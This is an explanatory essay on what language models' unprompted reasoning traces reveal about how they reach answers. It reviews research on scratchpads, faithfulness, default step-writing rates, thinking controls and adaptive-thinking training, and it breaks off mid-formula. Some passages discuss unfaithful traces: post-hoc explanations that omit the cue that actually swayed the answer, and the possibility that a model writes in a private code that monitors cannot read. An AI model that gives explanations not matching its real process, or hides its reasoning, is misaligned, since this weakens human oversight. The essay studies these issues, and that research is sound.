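# What language models' unprompted reasoning shows about how they approach a question

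## What an unprompted reasoning trace is and what it might reveal

A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The trace is unprompted when the request did not ask for steps or an explanation. Most people who use a chatbot have seen one, such as several lines of working before the answer to a plain question about a discount or a train timetable.

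A model's working may sometimes show how it approached the question, as it appears to. But a model can produce good working for several reasons, and only some of them relate to where the answer came from.

### How a model uses its own text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

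Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is one run of the network and ⊕ means "append". The text is all that carries over from one run to the next. (Real systems cache some intermediate values to save time, but the network would recompute exactly those values from the same text.) Levy and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board before each reset. Anyone in that position would start writing down partial results.

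Each run also has a fixed size, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, passes text through the same number of layers whether a question is hard or easy. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor arithmetic of that period's models partly to this limit. They had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. Once the model has written "carry 1", the next run can read it. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one did better the larger they were.

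Written steps can serve as working memory, and for some problems they have to. Within a single run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information can return to the earlier layers only through the written text, so any long enough series of dependent operations must pass through it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve, whereas without steps it can solve only a narrow class of problems. These results describe what a transformer could do with the right weights. As *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions, they don't show that training teaches a model to use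 its steps well.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so. Much of the reasoning people see in everyday answers probably comes from propensity. If a question takes two or three operations, the model may be able to answer it in a single run, but it writes out the working anyway.

### Chain of thought

Intermediate steps before an answer are usually called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) popularized the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples before a question, and the models imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this more than doubled the score of the largest models. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples and just added "Let's think step by step".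 Accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

Wei and colleagues ran two control experiments to test what the steps were doing. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra runs but nothing useful to read. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than asking for the answer alone. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared shorter and longer traces that a model had written for the same question, following the same plan. For every independently trained reasoning model among the 25 they tested, the extra length left accuracy essentially unchanged. These results suggest that the steps help because of what they contain.

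This made the steps look like a view into the model. Wei and colleagues called chain of thought an "interpretable window", though they added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

### Four texts that look alike

Steps on a screen can come about in four ways, and they are easy to mix up.

Some reasoning traces are elicited, meaning that the user asked for the reasoning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes a typical case in which the user added a request to explain the answer, the reply opened with a phrase about breaking the problem down step by step, and the model generated the rest by ordinary next-word prediction.

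Language models sometimes write out reasoning steps without being asked to. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) notes that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write a chain of thought by default when given a reasoning problem, and attributes this to the later stages of training. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports the same habit in small models but attributes it to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Both explanations have some merit. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that needs no special prompt. It starts the reply with the model's second, third or later choice of first token instead of the most likely one, and a chain of thought often follows. A model that usually gives only an answer can apparently still produce the steps without being prompted for them.

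Reasoning models are also trained to write out steps in a long trace before they answer. The trace usually goes in a thinking channel, a part of the output that special tags separate from the reply. *AdaCoT* (2025) prints an instruction that tells the model to put its thinking between two such tags and the answer after them. The user did not ask for these steps either; the model writes them because of its training. Korbak and colleagues explain that this training mostly rewards the final answer, so the steps are under pressure to be useful. By contrast, steps in an ordinary reply are under the same pressure to look helpful as any other sentence the user will read. The trace and the reply also may not match, and *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) checks for cases where a model guesses in its thinking channel and then gives the user a tidy derivation.

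Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that an explanation requested after a model has answered is a separate computation, which starts from the finished answer and need not involve whatever produced it. In the experiment behind this point, models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain option, always a wrong one. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4 percent.

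### Why steps that nobody asked for are of interest

If explanations requested after a model has answered are unreliable, a researcher might instead ask the model to show its reasoning before it answers. But that request becomes part of the input, so it can change the answer as well as make it longer.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three mid-sized models answer survey questions about affordable housing. When a model had to give a short reason before its choice, the choice differed from the matching reply without a reason in 20.6 to 35.3 percent of comparisons. Part of that difference may be chance, since replies were sampled randomly and the same prompt can produce different choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, saw a similar effect when 20 models chose between gambles. Asking for an explanation shifted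 every model's choices, but it affected conversational models more than reasoning models, perhaps because reasoning models write out steps whatever the prompt. They also cite older psychological evidence that people judge differently when they have to explain their reasons.

Prompting a model to reason step by step can make it less accurate. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly." Among models that scored above 75 percent when asked directly, a step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by about 11 percent on average.

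An unprompted trace avoids this problem because the model wrote it in response to the question as the user put it. This advantage is limited, since the company that runs a chatbot may have added instructions that the user never sees, and training has shaped the model's habit of writing steps. Unprompted traces also exist only for the questions on which the model happened to write them.

### Three replies about a cave of bats

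One trick question shows how much readers tend to infer from a reply. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) included it in a set they gave to people and to OpenAI models in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. A colony of bats in a cave doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days, and the task is to say when the cave was half full. The answer that springs to mind is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59, since one more doubling fills the cave.

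GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model, answered "30 days" to a doubling problem with a total of 60 days. Most readers will conclude that it halved 60. That conclusion attributes a strategy to the model, meaning a general procedure for solving a kind of problem. A strategy predicts answers and errors on new cases. For example, "halve the total" predicts 11 when the doubling takes 22 days. The mistake is informative here because few procedures lead to 30. Still, a single reply can't show whether the network divided 60 by two or completed a familiar pattern of words.

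Now suppose the reply is just "59". The model may have worked out the answer without writing down the steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a good deal of evidence for this kind of unwritten multi-step computation. The model may also have seen the puzzle before, or it may have picked up a shortcut. The answer to every question of this type in the set is the total minus one, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that seven solved examples were enough to raise GPT-3-davinci-003 from 12 to 92 percent correct. A model that has learned to subtract one gives the same answers to these questions as a model that reasons from the doubling. Asking when the cave was a quarter full would distinguish them, because the right answer is 58 and the shortcut still gives 59.

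The reply from ChatGPT-3.5, which the preprint of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), prints in full, was a derivation. With B for the number of bats at the start, it runs:

0.5 × 2⁶⁰ × B = 2ⁿ × B

0.5 × 2⁶⁰ = 2ⁿ

n = 60 + log₂(0.5) = 60 − 1 = 59

A step is the unit into which someone divides a trace for analysis, and each study has to say which unit it uses. The full reply has about eight steps if we count sentences and equations, but three if we count algebraic moves (setting up the equation, canceling B, and taking the logarithm).

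### What a reader may claim

The derivation invites the conclusion that the model solved the problem by algebra. That runs together three claims. Call the algebraic procedure P.

1. The text displays P.
2. The written steps changed the answer.
3. The network computes by P.

Anyone who can follow the algebra can check that the text displays P. Whether the steps changed the answer depends on what the model would have replied without them or with different steps, and whether the network computes by P depends on its internal activity.

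A text can display P without having affected the answer. For example, a derivation that the model writes after the answer can't have affected it, even if the derivation is flawless. Steps written before the answer may also have no effect. ChatGPT-3.5 might have arrived at 59 by subtracting one and written the algebra because solutions to math problems usually look like that. It did about as well on these questions when told not to explain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls a trace sufficient if the answer can be predicted from it, and necessary if altering it alters the answer. The bat derivation is sufficient, since a person who saw only the algebra could name the answer. Reading the derivation can't establish whether it is necessary, which has to be tested by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

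Written steps can also affect the answer even when the network uses a different method from the one they suggest. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program writes each number down and uses the list to get the next, so its answers depend on the list, but the list doesn't reveal the method. One way to reach 42 is to multiply the list by its own reverse and add up the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Another is to multiply the last number by 3, a factor that depends only on the position in the list. Both methods produce the same list, but if the 5 is changed to a 6 just before the final step, the first gives 44 and the second still gives 42. A program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, which would mislead anyone who took the list at face value.

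Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a trace reports what actually led the model to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that human readers cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, and that faithfulness comes in degrees because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

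Levy and colleagues hold that the steps are not a faithful explanation and that researchers should stop reading them as one. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could in principle use words in a private code, but they expect models that learned from human writing to mostly use words as people do. They therefore expect an attentive reader to learn something true from the steps on hard problems. The second view seems more likely to be right for long, difficult problems, where the network needs the text to reach an answer. It gives much less reason to trust the steps in the bat problem. When ChatGPT-3.5 produced "59", the text already contained "60 − 1", so a single subtraction would have been enough. The −1 could be a remembered fact about logarithms, and the opening equation could follow a pattern common in textbook solutions. Each of these pieces came from separate runs of the network,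 and any of them might have used a method that doesn't appear in the algebra.

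## Whether a model shows steps at all in an ordinary answer

The presence of steps is the simplest thing to notice about a reply, and readers tend to infer too much from it. They can't safely conclude that written working produced a correct answer, or that a model that wrote only an answer did not reason. The experiments that best show this date from 2023 and 2024, and the models in them are long out of date. Newer measurements show how often more recent models write steps unasked.

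### Trick questions before and after ChatGPT

The bat question comes from a set of 150 that Hagendorff and colleagues gave to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people. Fifty of the questions are about doubling, like the bat question, 50 are about prices, and 50 are about rates. In one price question, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the intuitive answer is 40 cents. In one rate question, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. Four people would also need 7 hours to tailor 4 jackets, but the intuitive answer is 4 hours. The questions were new because the classic versions were probably in the models' training data.

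Since each question has one tempting wrong answer, the researchers could sort replies by hand into correct answers, tempting answers and other mistakes. They also noted which replies worked through some steps first. In percent:

| | Correct | Tempting answer | Other mistakes | Replies with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 | one person |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 | 97 |
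| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 85 |

GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for the trap more often than people did. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training that model further for conversation, so the two are probably about the same size, and the habit of writing steps presumably came from the extra training. The figures for ChatGPT-4 are slightly uncertain because the journal version puts the share of its replies with steps at 85 percent in one place and 84 in another. It also lists the model as solving 24 percent of the questions without steps, which can't be right if 84 percent of the replies had them.

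### Whether the steps made the answers right

It is natural to think that ChatGPT improved because it had started writing things down. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. ChatGPT wrote steps before its answers, and most of the answers were right.
2. GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote no steps, and most of its answers were wrong.
3. The models differ in no other way that matters for these questions.
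4. So ChatGPT would have got most of the questions wrong without its steps.

The first two premises are just the counts in the table. The third is doubtful because the training that taught ChatGPT to write steps may also have made it better at answering without them.

Some evidence suggests that steps can matter here. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote steps every time, and its share of correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent. This comparison involves only one model, so it doesn't depend on the third premise. But the algebra was often bad. Tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, while other mistakes rose from 15 to 43 percent, so more than half of the replies that avoided the tempting answer were still wrong.

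The researchers then tested whether ChatGPT needed the written steps to answer correctly. They asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and the steps disappeared from both versions' replies. ChatGPT-3.5's share of correct answers changed by 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT-4's share fell from 95 to 88 percent, a difference of about ten answers out of 150, and it gave the tempting answer to 10 percent of the questions, up from none. The written steps were therefore unnecessary for the great majority of these questions, although they may have saved ChatGPT-4 from a few mistakes.

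The experiment shows that the model can reach the answer without writing steps, but leaves open whether the steps contributed when it did write them. A ban on steps may make the model use another method. ChatGPT-3.5 might get 59 from its algebra when it is free to write, and by subtracting one when it isn't. Settling the question would require changing the steps themselves, for example by cutting them off and demanding an answer at once.

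Each of the three kinds of question has a simple formula. Subtracting one solves every doubling question, and the answer to a rate question is the time already given. The answer to a price question is the total minus the difference, divided by two. Two solved examples raised GPT-3-davinci-003's score on the rate questions from 2 to 92 percent, but it needed 30 to reach 78 percent on the price questions. Hagendorff and colleagues think it likely that ChatGPT's training included enough similar puzzles to explain its results. They find this explanation less convincing for a separate set of 50 questions with false assumptions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (it is in Barcelona). Those questions share no formula, yet ChatGPT-4 spotted the problem in 88 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3-davinci-003.

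To detect memorized answers, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) removed the trick from well-known riddles but kept the wording. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, ran a similar check on Hagendorff's 150 questions. Their model, Jev, writes no reasoning text. It takes a list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev chose the correct answer to 99 percent of the questions and to 96 percent of versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it wasn't simply avoiding tempting answers. The result confirms that a model can answer these questions correctly without writing any text, although choosing among four options is easier than producing an answer, because each option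 can be checked against the question.

An intermediate result that the model can read may be essential for some short puzzles, even if it is unnecessary for others. Yang and colleagues had Jev choose a move in a small game against a rational opponent, with all the payoffs in view. In games where the move with the best average payoff was the wrong choice, Jev was right only 33 percent of the time, no better than guessing among three moves. In a separate call, Jev predicted the opponent's move correctly 90 percent of the time. When a program wrote Jev's prediction into the input and called Jev again, accuracy in those games rose to 94 percent. Jev could not both predict the move and use the prediction in a single call.

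### Steps on arithmetic but not on shuffled balls

If models wrote steps whenever a problem called for them, then the presence of steps would at least reveal something about the problem. ChatGPT did not behave like this in early 2023. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, gave it twelve sets of questions in three ways. In one condition they followed the question with words such as "the answer is", which push a model to answer at once. In another they gave the question alone, and in a third they added "Let's think step by step". These were some of the accuracies, in percent:

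| | Pushed to answer | Question alone | Asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Dates | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |

On arithmetic, ChatGPT did about as well with the bare question as when asked for steps, and the sample replies show why: it was writing the steps anyway. On shuffled objects it was not. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, Alice, Bob and Claire hold a brown, a red and a purple ball. Bob and Claire swap, then Alice and Claire, then Alice and Bob, and the question is which ball Bob ends up with. Given the question alone, ChatGPT just picked brown. Asked for steps, it followed the swaps and correctly chose red. (It also wrote that Alice ended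 up with the brown ball, when she would have the purple one, but the question was only about Bob.)

We would expect almost the opposite from a model that writes steps when it needs them. Without steps, ChatGPT did no better on the shuffled objects than the 33 percent it would have scored by guessing among the three options. Writing the steps would have doubled its score.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had memorized an instruction. It was trained partly on tasks paired with instructions. If arithmetic problems often came with a request to reason step by step, the model may have learned to reason that way on such problems even without the request. In support, they note that OpenAI confirmed using training problems from GSM8K for GPT-4, a later model. However, they had no access to ChatGPT's training data, and they say their conjecture needs more rigorous tests.

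Some of their numbers fit the conjecture badly. They treat arithmetic as the special case, but the date questions show the same pattern: the bare question gives a large gain, and asking for steps adds little. They also infer that ChatGPT had trained on CommonsenseQA with step-by-step instructions, because asking for steps did not help there. But asking for steps lowered GPT-3's score on that set from 68.8 to 64.6 percent, and they use GPT-3 as an example of a model without such training.

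A more ordinary explanation for the commonsense result is that steps rarely help with such questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95 percent of the benefit came when the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Steps mostly helped models carry out calculations. In a small later comparison, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that steps changed the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 3 points or less on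 four sets of commonsense and story-based questions, but raised it by 8 points on a fifth, StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions often need two facts put together.

A weaker version of the explanation from Chen and colleagues seems more likely to be right. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems are common in textbooks and in the data companies use for training, with or without an instruction attached, but worked solutions to ball-swapping puzzles are rare. A model that learned from such text would write steps where people usually show their working. If so, steps in a reply are evidence of how the model classified the question, but only weak evidence of whether it needed the steps to answer.

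### What the model might have written instead

A missing trace is even harder to interpret. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that a model that answers immediately might have written out a full derivation if a single word had been different. They worked mostly with models that had received no training after pretraining.

Text-generation software often picks the most likely token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate reply with each of the model's ten most likely first tokens, then completed all ten greedily. One of their questions was about the price of 16 glasses at a shop where a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60 percent of that. The correct answer is $64, since eight glasses cost $5 each and eight cost $3 each. Starting from the most likely first token, Google's PaLM-2 Large replied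 "$60.00". Several of the other replies also gave 60. Starting from the tenth most likely token, the model calculated the full price of 16 glasses, subtracted the discount on eight of them, and arrived at 64.

The model behaved similarly when asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Its greedy reply was "odd", without explanation. With two of the less likely openings, it first stated the year, 1964, and then correctly answered "even".

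A method for finding the good replies can't simply take the most common answer, which in the case of the glasses was 60. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its answer instead. For every token of the answer, they took the probability of the most likely token, p₁, and subtracted the probability of the runner-up, p₂. Then they averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

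A Δ near 1 means that the model gave almost no probability to any other candidate. Δ was 0.029 for the greedy reply about the glasses and 0.994 for the reply with the derivation. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the most confident of the ten replies contained steps 88 percent of the time. Choosing the most confident reply raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on the full test from 34.8 to 63.2 percent, close to the 67.8 percent of Google's instruction-tuned version. Drawing ten random replies and taking the most common answer reached only 40.6 percent, because nearly all of them began with a direct answer.

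The high confidence needs careful interpretation because the text already contained "= 64" when the model named $64 as the price, as with the "60 − 1" in the bat derivation. A model could be just as confident after a neat derivation with a mistake in it.

The method helps less on longer puzzles. On puzzles that ask whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the method raised accuracy from 70 to 94 percent with two possible flips, but only from 53 to 57 percent with three. Wang and Zhou report that the models could usually find a correct path when it took one or two steps, and began to struggle at three. For the longer puzzles, worked examples in the prompt seemed to teach the models a procedure they would not have produced on their own.

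So a reply without steps doesn't show that the model is unable to produce them, or that it went through the same steps silently. The derivation for the glasses leads to 64, but the model answered 60, so its answer didn't come from an unwritten version of that derivation. The missing steps do show that the model was more likely to begin with a direct answer. Training for conversation changes these likelihoods. Wang and Zhou found that in models that companies had trained to follow instructions, most of the replies with steps had already moved up to the first few candidates.

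### Default answers since 2025

By 2025, writing steps unasked had become normal for chat models. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, asking each question 25 times in each condition. They told the model to answer directly without explanation in one condition and to think step by step in another. In the default condition they gave neither instruction, and also dropped their instruction about how to format the answer. In most cases the models then wrote a short series of steps before answering.

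Comparing a request for steps with a request for a direct answer can overstate the benefit of asking for steps, because the direct request removes steps that many models would otherwise have written. Meincke and colleagues found that models without built-in reasoning scored 4.4 to 13.5 percent higher on average when asked for steps than when asked for a direct answer, although the smallest gain could have been chance. Compared with the default prompt, asking for steps made little difference to models that already wrote them. In reasoning models, it changed average scores by about 3 percent in either direction. The report doesn't give the exact rate at which models wrote steps by default, and it covers only hard science questions, where steps are most to be expected.

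Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, provide the rates. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. For this measurement the researchers switched the models' separate thinking off, or down to the minimum in Gemini's case. The prompt asked only for a final answer in a box. A reply counted as showing reasoning if the text before the answer contained at least one real inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. An opening phrase or a restatement of the question was not enough. GPT-5.5 did the classifying, and on a sample of 600 replies its verdicts matched those of five human annotators 98.8 percent of the time. The share of replies that showed reasoning was, in percent:

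| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no other instruction | 5.2 | 45.6 | 99.7 |
| Told to answer without any reasoning | 0.1 | 5.4 | 62.0 |

Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to how open-ended the answer is, but the subject matter differs too. Both open-ended sets consist of math problems, and neither yes/no set does. To separate the two effects, they rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in the other formats and tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on all three versions. It showed reasoning in 90 percent of replies to the open-ended versions, 87 percent with the original options, and 37 percent when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. A yes/no format clearly suppresses steps. Removing the options made hardly any difference, so the large gap between the last two columns of the table is probably due more to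 math than to format.

The multiple-choice results by subject show the same pattern. Qwen3-32B showed reasoning on 60 percent of the science and math questions in MMLU, but on only 4 percent of the humanities questions. The rate also varies by model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed reasoning on more than 80 percent of the questions in both groups. The overall percentages mostly reflect the two smaller Qwen models, which supplied about three quarters of all the replies.

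The second row of the table gives results for models that were again told not to show steps. ChatGPT had dropped its steps completely on the trick questions in 2023, but these models still showed reasoning in 62 percent of their replies to open-ended math problems. Their accuracy on those problems fell by about 15 points, while accuracy on the other formats changed little. For four of the models, Lei and colleagues also tried a stricter method. They began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model had to give an answer first. Counting only that first answer, accuracy fell from 84 to 33 percent on the open-ended problems and from 84 to 75 percent on the yes/no questions. Some of the lost points reflect empty or broken boxes, but those made up less than 6 percent of the open-ended replies. Unlike ChatGPT on the bat problems, the models evidently had no equally good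 way to answer most of these math problems without steps.

Counts like these combine explanations addressed to the user with working that would normally go in the thinking channel. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes a case of such working in a reply, in which Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty and wrote phrases such as "wait" in its answer to a competition math problem. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that these leaks can improve accuracy. When researchers trained models further with thinking switched off, much of the gain in accuracy came from thinking that had moved into the reply rather than from better direct answers.

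*Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts hesitation, self-correction and first-person remarks about the process as leaked working, and an orderly derivation under headings like "Step 1" as an explanation for the user. By that rule, ChatGPT-3.5's algebra about the bats was an explanation. But the rule is based on style, and a tidy derivation can still contain the intermediate results that the model needed to reach its answer.

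## How training and product settings decide how much reasoning is written and shown

Whether a 2023 chat model wrote out steps depended mostly on its training. In current systems, a setting chosen in advance often determines this. Two people can ask the same model the same question and only one may get a long reasoning trace, because the other is using an app whose developer turned thinking off. A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning that nobody outside the company sees. The amount of reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what determined it.

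### Switches, effort levels and routers

A hybrid model can write a trace in its thinking channel or go straight to the reply. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six such models with different controls. Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 have an on/off switch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has three levels of effort, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepts a maximum number of thinking tokens.

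OpenAI's developer guide lists seven effort levels for its commercial models, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. The level guides how much a model thinks but doesn't fix an amount. Many developers never change the setting, so the default matters. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the developer asks for it, while earlier models reason at medium effort by default. A developer who relied on the default and switched from an older model to GPT-5.1 would have lost the reasoning on every question.

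Anthropic has moved from fixed thinking budgets toward letting the model choose how much to think. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older method and includes a sample request that allows 10,000 tokens of thinking for a question about prime numbers. Under the newer method, described in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and developers can influence that choice with an effort level or written instructions. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a developer tries to disable thinking or set a fixed budget. Developers can still turn thinking off on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

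A router can also make the choice by estimating how hard a question is and sending it to a thinking or a non-thinking mode, or to one of two separate models. When Ning and colleagues had models act as their own routers in a separate first call, about 60 percent of the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school math problems, went to the non-thinking mode. They also tried starting every reply without thinking and switching it on partway if the text showed a sign of uncertainty, either a word such as "wait" or a point where the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Thinking that starts this way indicates that the model ran into some trouble, but the developers chose how much trouble was enough to trigger it.

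### How a model learns when to think

In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to decide whether to reason before answering. They first fine-tuned the models on math solutions in two formats. Some solutions began with a marker for thinking, followed by a long reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1. The others began with a marker for not thinking, followed by an empty thinking block and a reply from DeepSeek-V3. After this stage the models could produce both formats but had not been trained to pick one based on the question.

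The preference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Xu and colleagues write the goal as a score with two parts:

U = R_acc + γ × R_len

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_len is higher for shorter outputs, and γ sets how much brevity counts.

Simply adding the two parts causes a problem in GRPO, the training method they used, because GRPO grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

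Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four correct answers to a question, three short ones that each earn a reward of 1.2 and a long one that earns 1.0. The mean reward is 1.15, and the long answer falls about 1.7 standard deviations below it, so its advantage is about −1.7. Training then discourages the long answer as if it were a mistake. If this happens often enough, the model may stop thinking even on questions where thinking would help. Xu and colleagues avoided this by grading answers on correctness alone and then adding a small bonus to the advantage of the short correct ones, so a long correct answer never gets a negative advantage.

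A model can stop thinking even without a penalty for length. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about documents, such as which department had issued a memo. Under ordinary GRPO, it soon stopped thinking on every question, even complex ones. They attribute this to GRPO dividing the reward among an answer's tokens, so that each token in a short answer gets a larger share. The missing traces of such a model result from how its training divided the reward, so we can't infer anything about the questions from them.

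### When the choice to think reflects difficulty

Xu and colleagues trained models that did learn to tell questions apart. They tested the models on MATH-500 and on two years of AIME, a much harder competition for strong high-school students. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each system skipped thinking. The last row is for a router that chose between separate thinking and non-thinking models.

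| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 42.5 | 40.4 |
| 7B model after | 77.6 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.5B model before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 54.2 | 46.2 |
| 1.5B model after | 69.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Router, 7B models | 81.8 | 31.2 | 27.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, whether the models thought before answering had almost nothing to do with difficulty, and the smaller model skipped thinking more often on the competition problems. Afterwards, both models mostly thought when it helped. A 7B model that always thought scored 90.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.1 percent for one that never did. The gap was wider on AIME 2024, at 65.6 to 25.5 percent. The model that chose when to think beat both, scoring 92.4 and 69.2 percent respectively.

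Two details suggest that the choice depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model. The smaller model, for which all of these problems are harder, skipped thinking less often on every set. Xu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with two earlier methods that reward brevity in other ways. The skip rates were nearly the same, at about 78 percent on MATH-500 and 10 to 14 percent on the AIME sets, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from one particular formula. But all three methods favored short correct answers, and a stronger preference for brevity would presumably have raised the skip rate on every set. It is therefore safer to compare one model's choices on different questions than to draw conclusions from how often it thinks overall.

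The model picks a mode with the first token of its output, before it has written any working. It predicts which mode to use from the wording of the question, so saying that it "found this question hard" overstates what happened. AIME problems have a recognizable style, and a model that had merely learned to think when a problem looked like competition math would produce much the same table. Giving it an easy problem written in that style would help to show whether it responds to difficulty or style, as would comparing its choices on easy and hard problems within one set.

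Other training schemes build different meanings into the choice. Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-Reasoner*, trained a model on questions about images, charts and math by having it attempt each question several times with thinking and several times without. For question i, they computed

Δᵢ = success rate with thinking − success rate without

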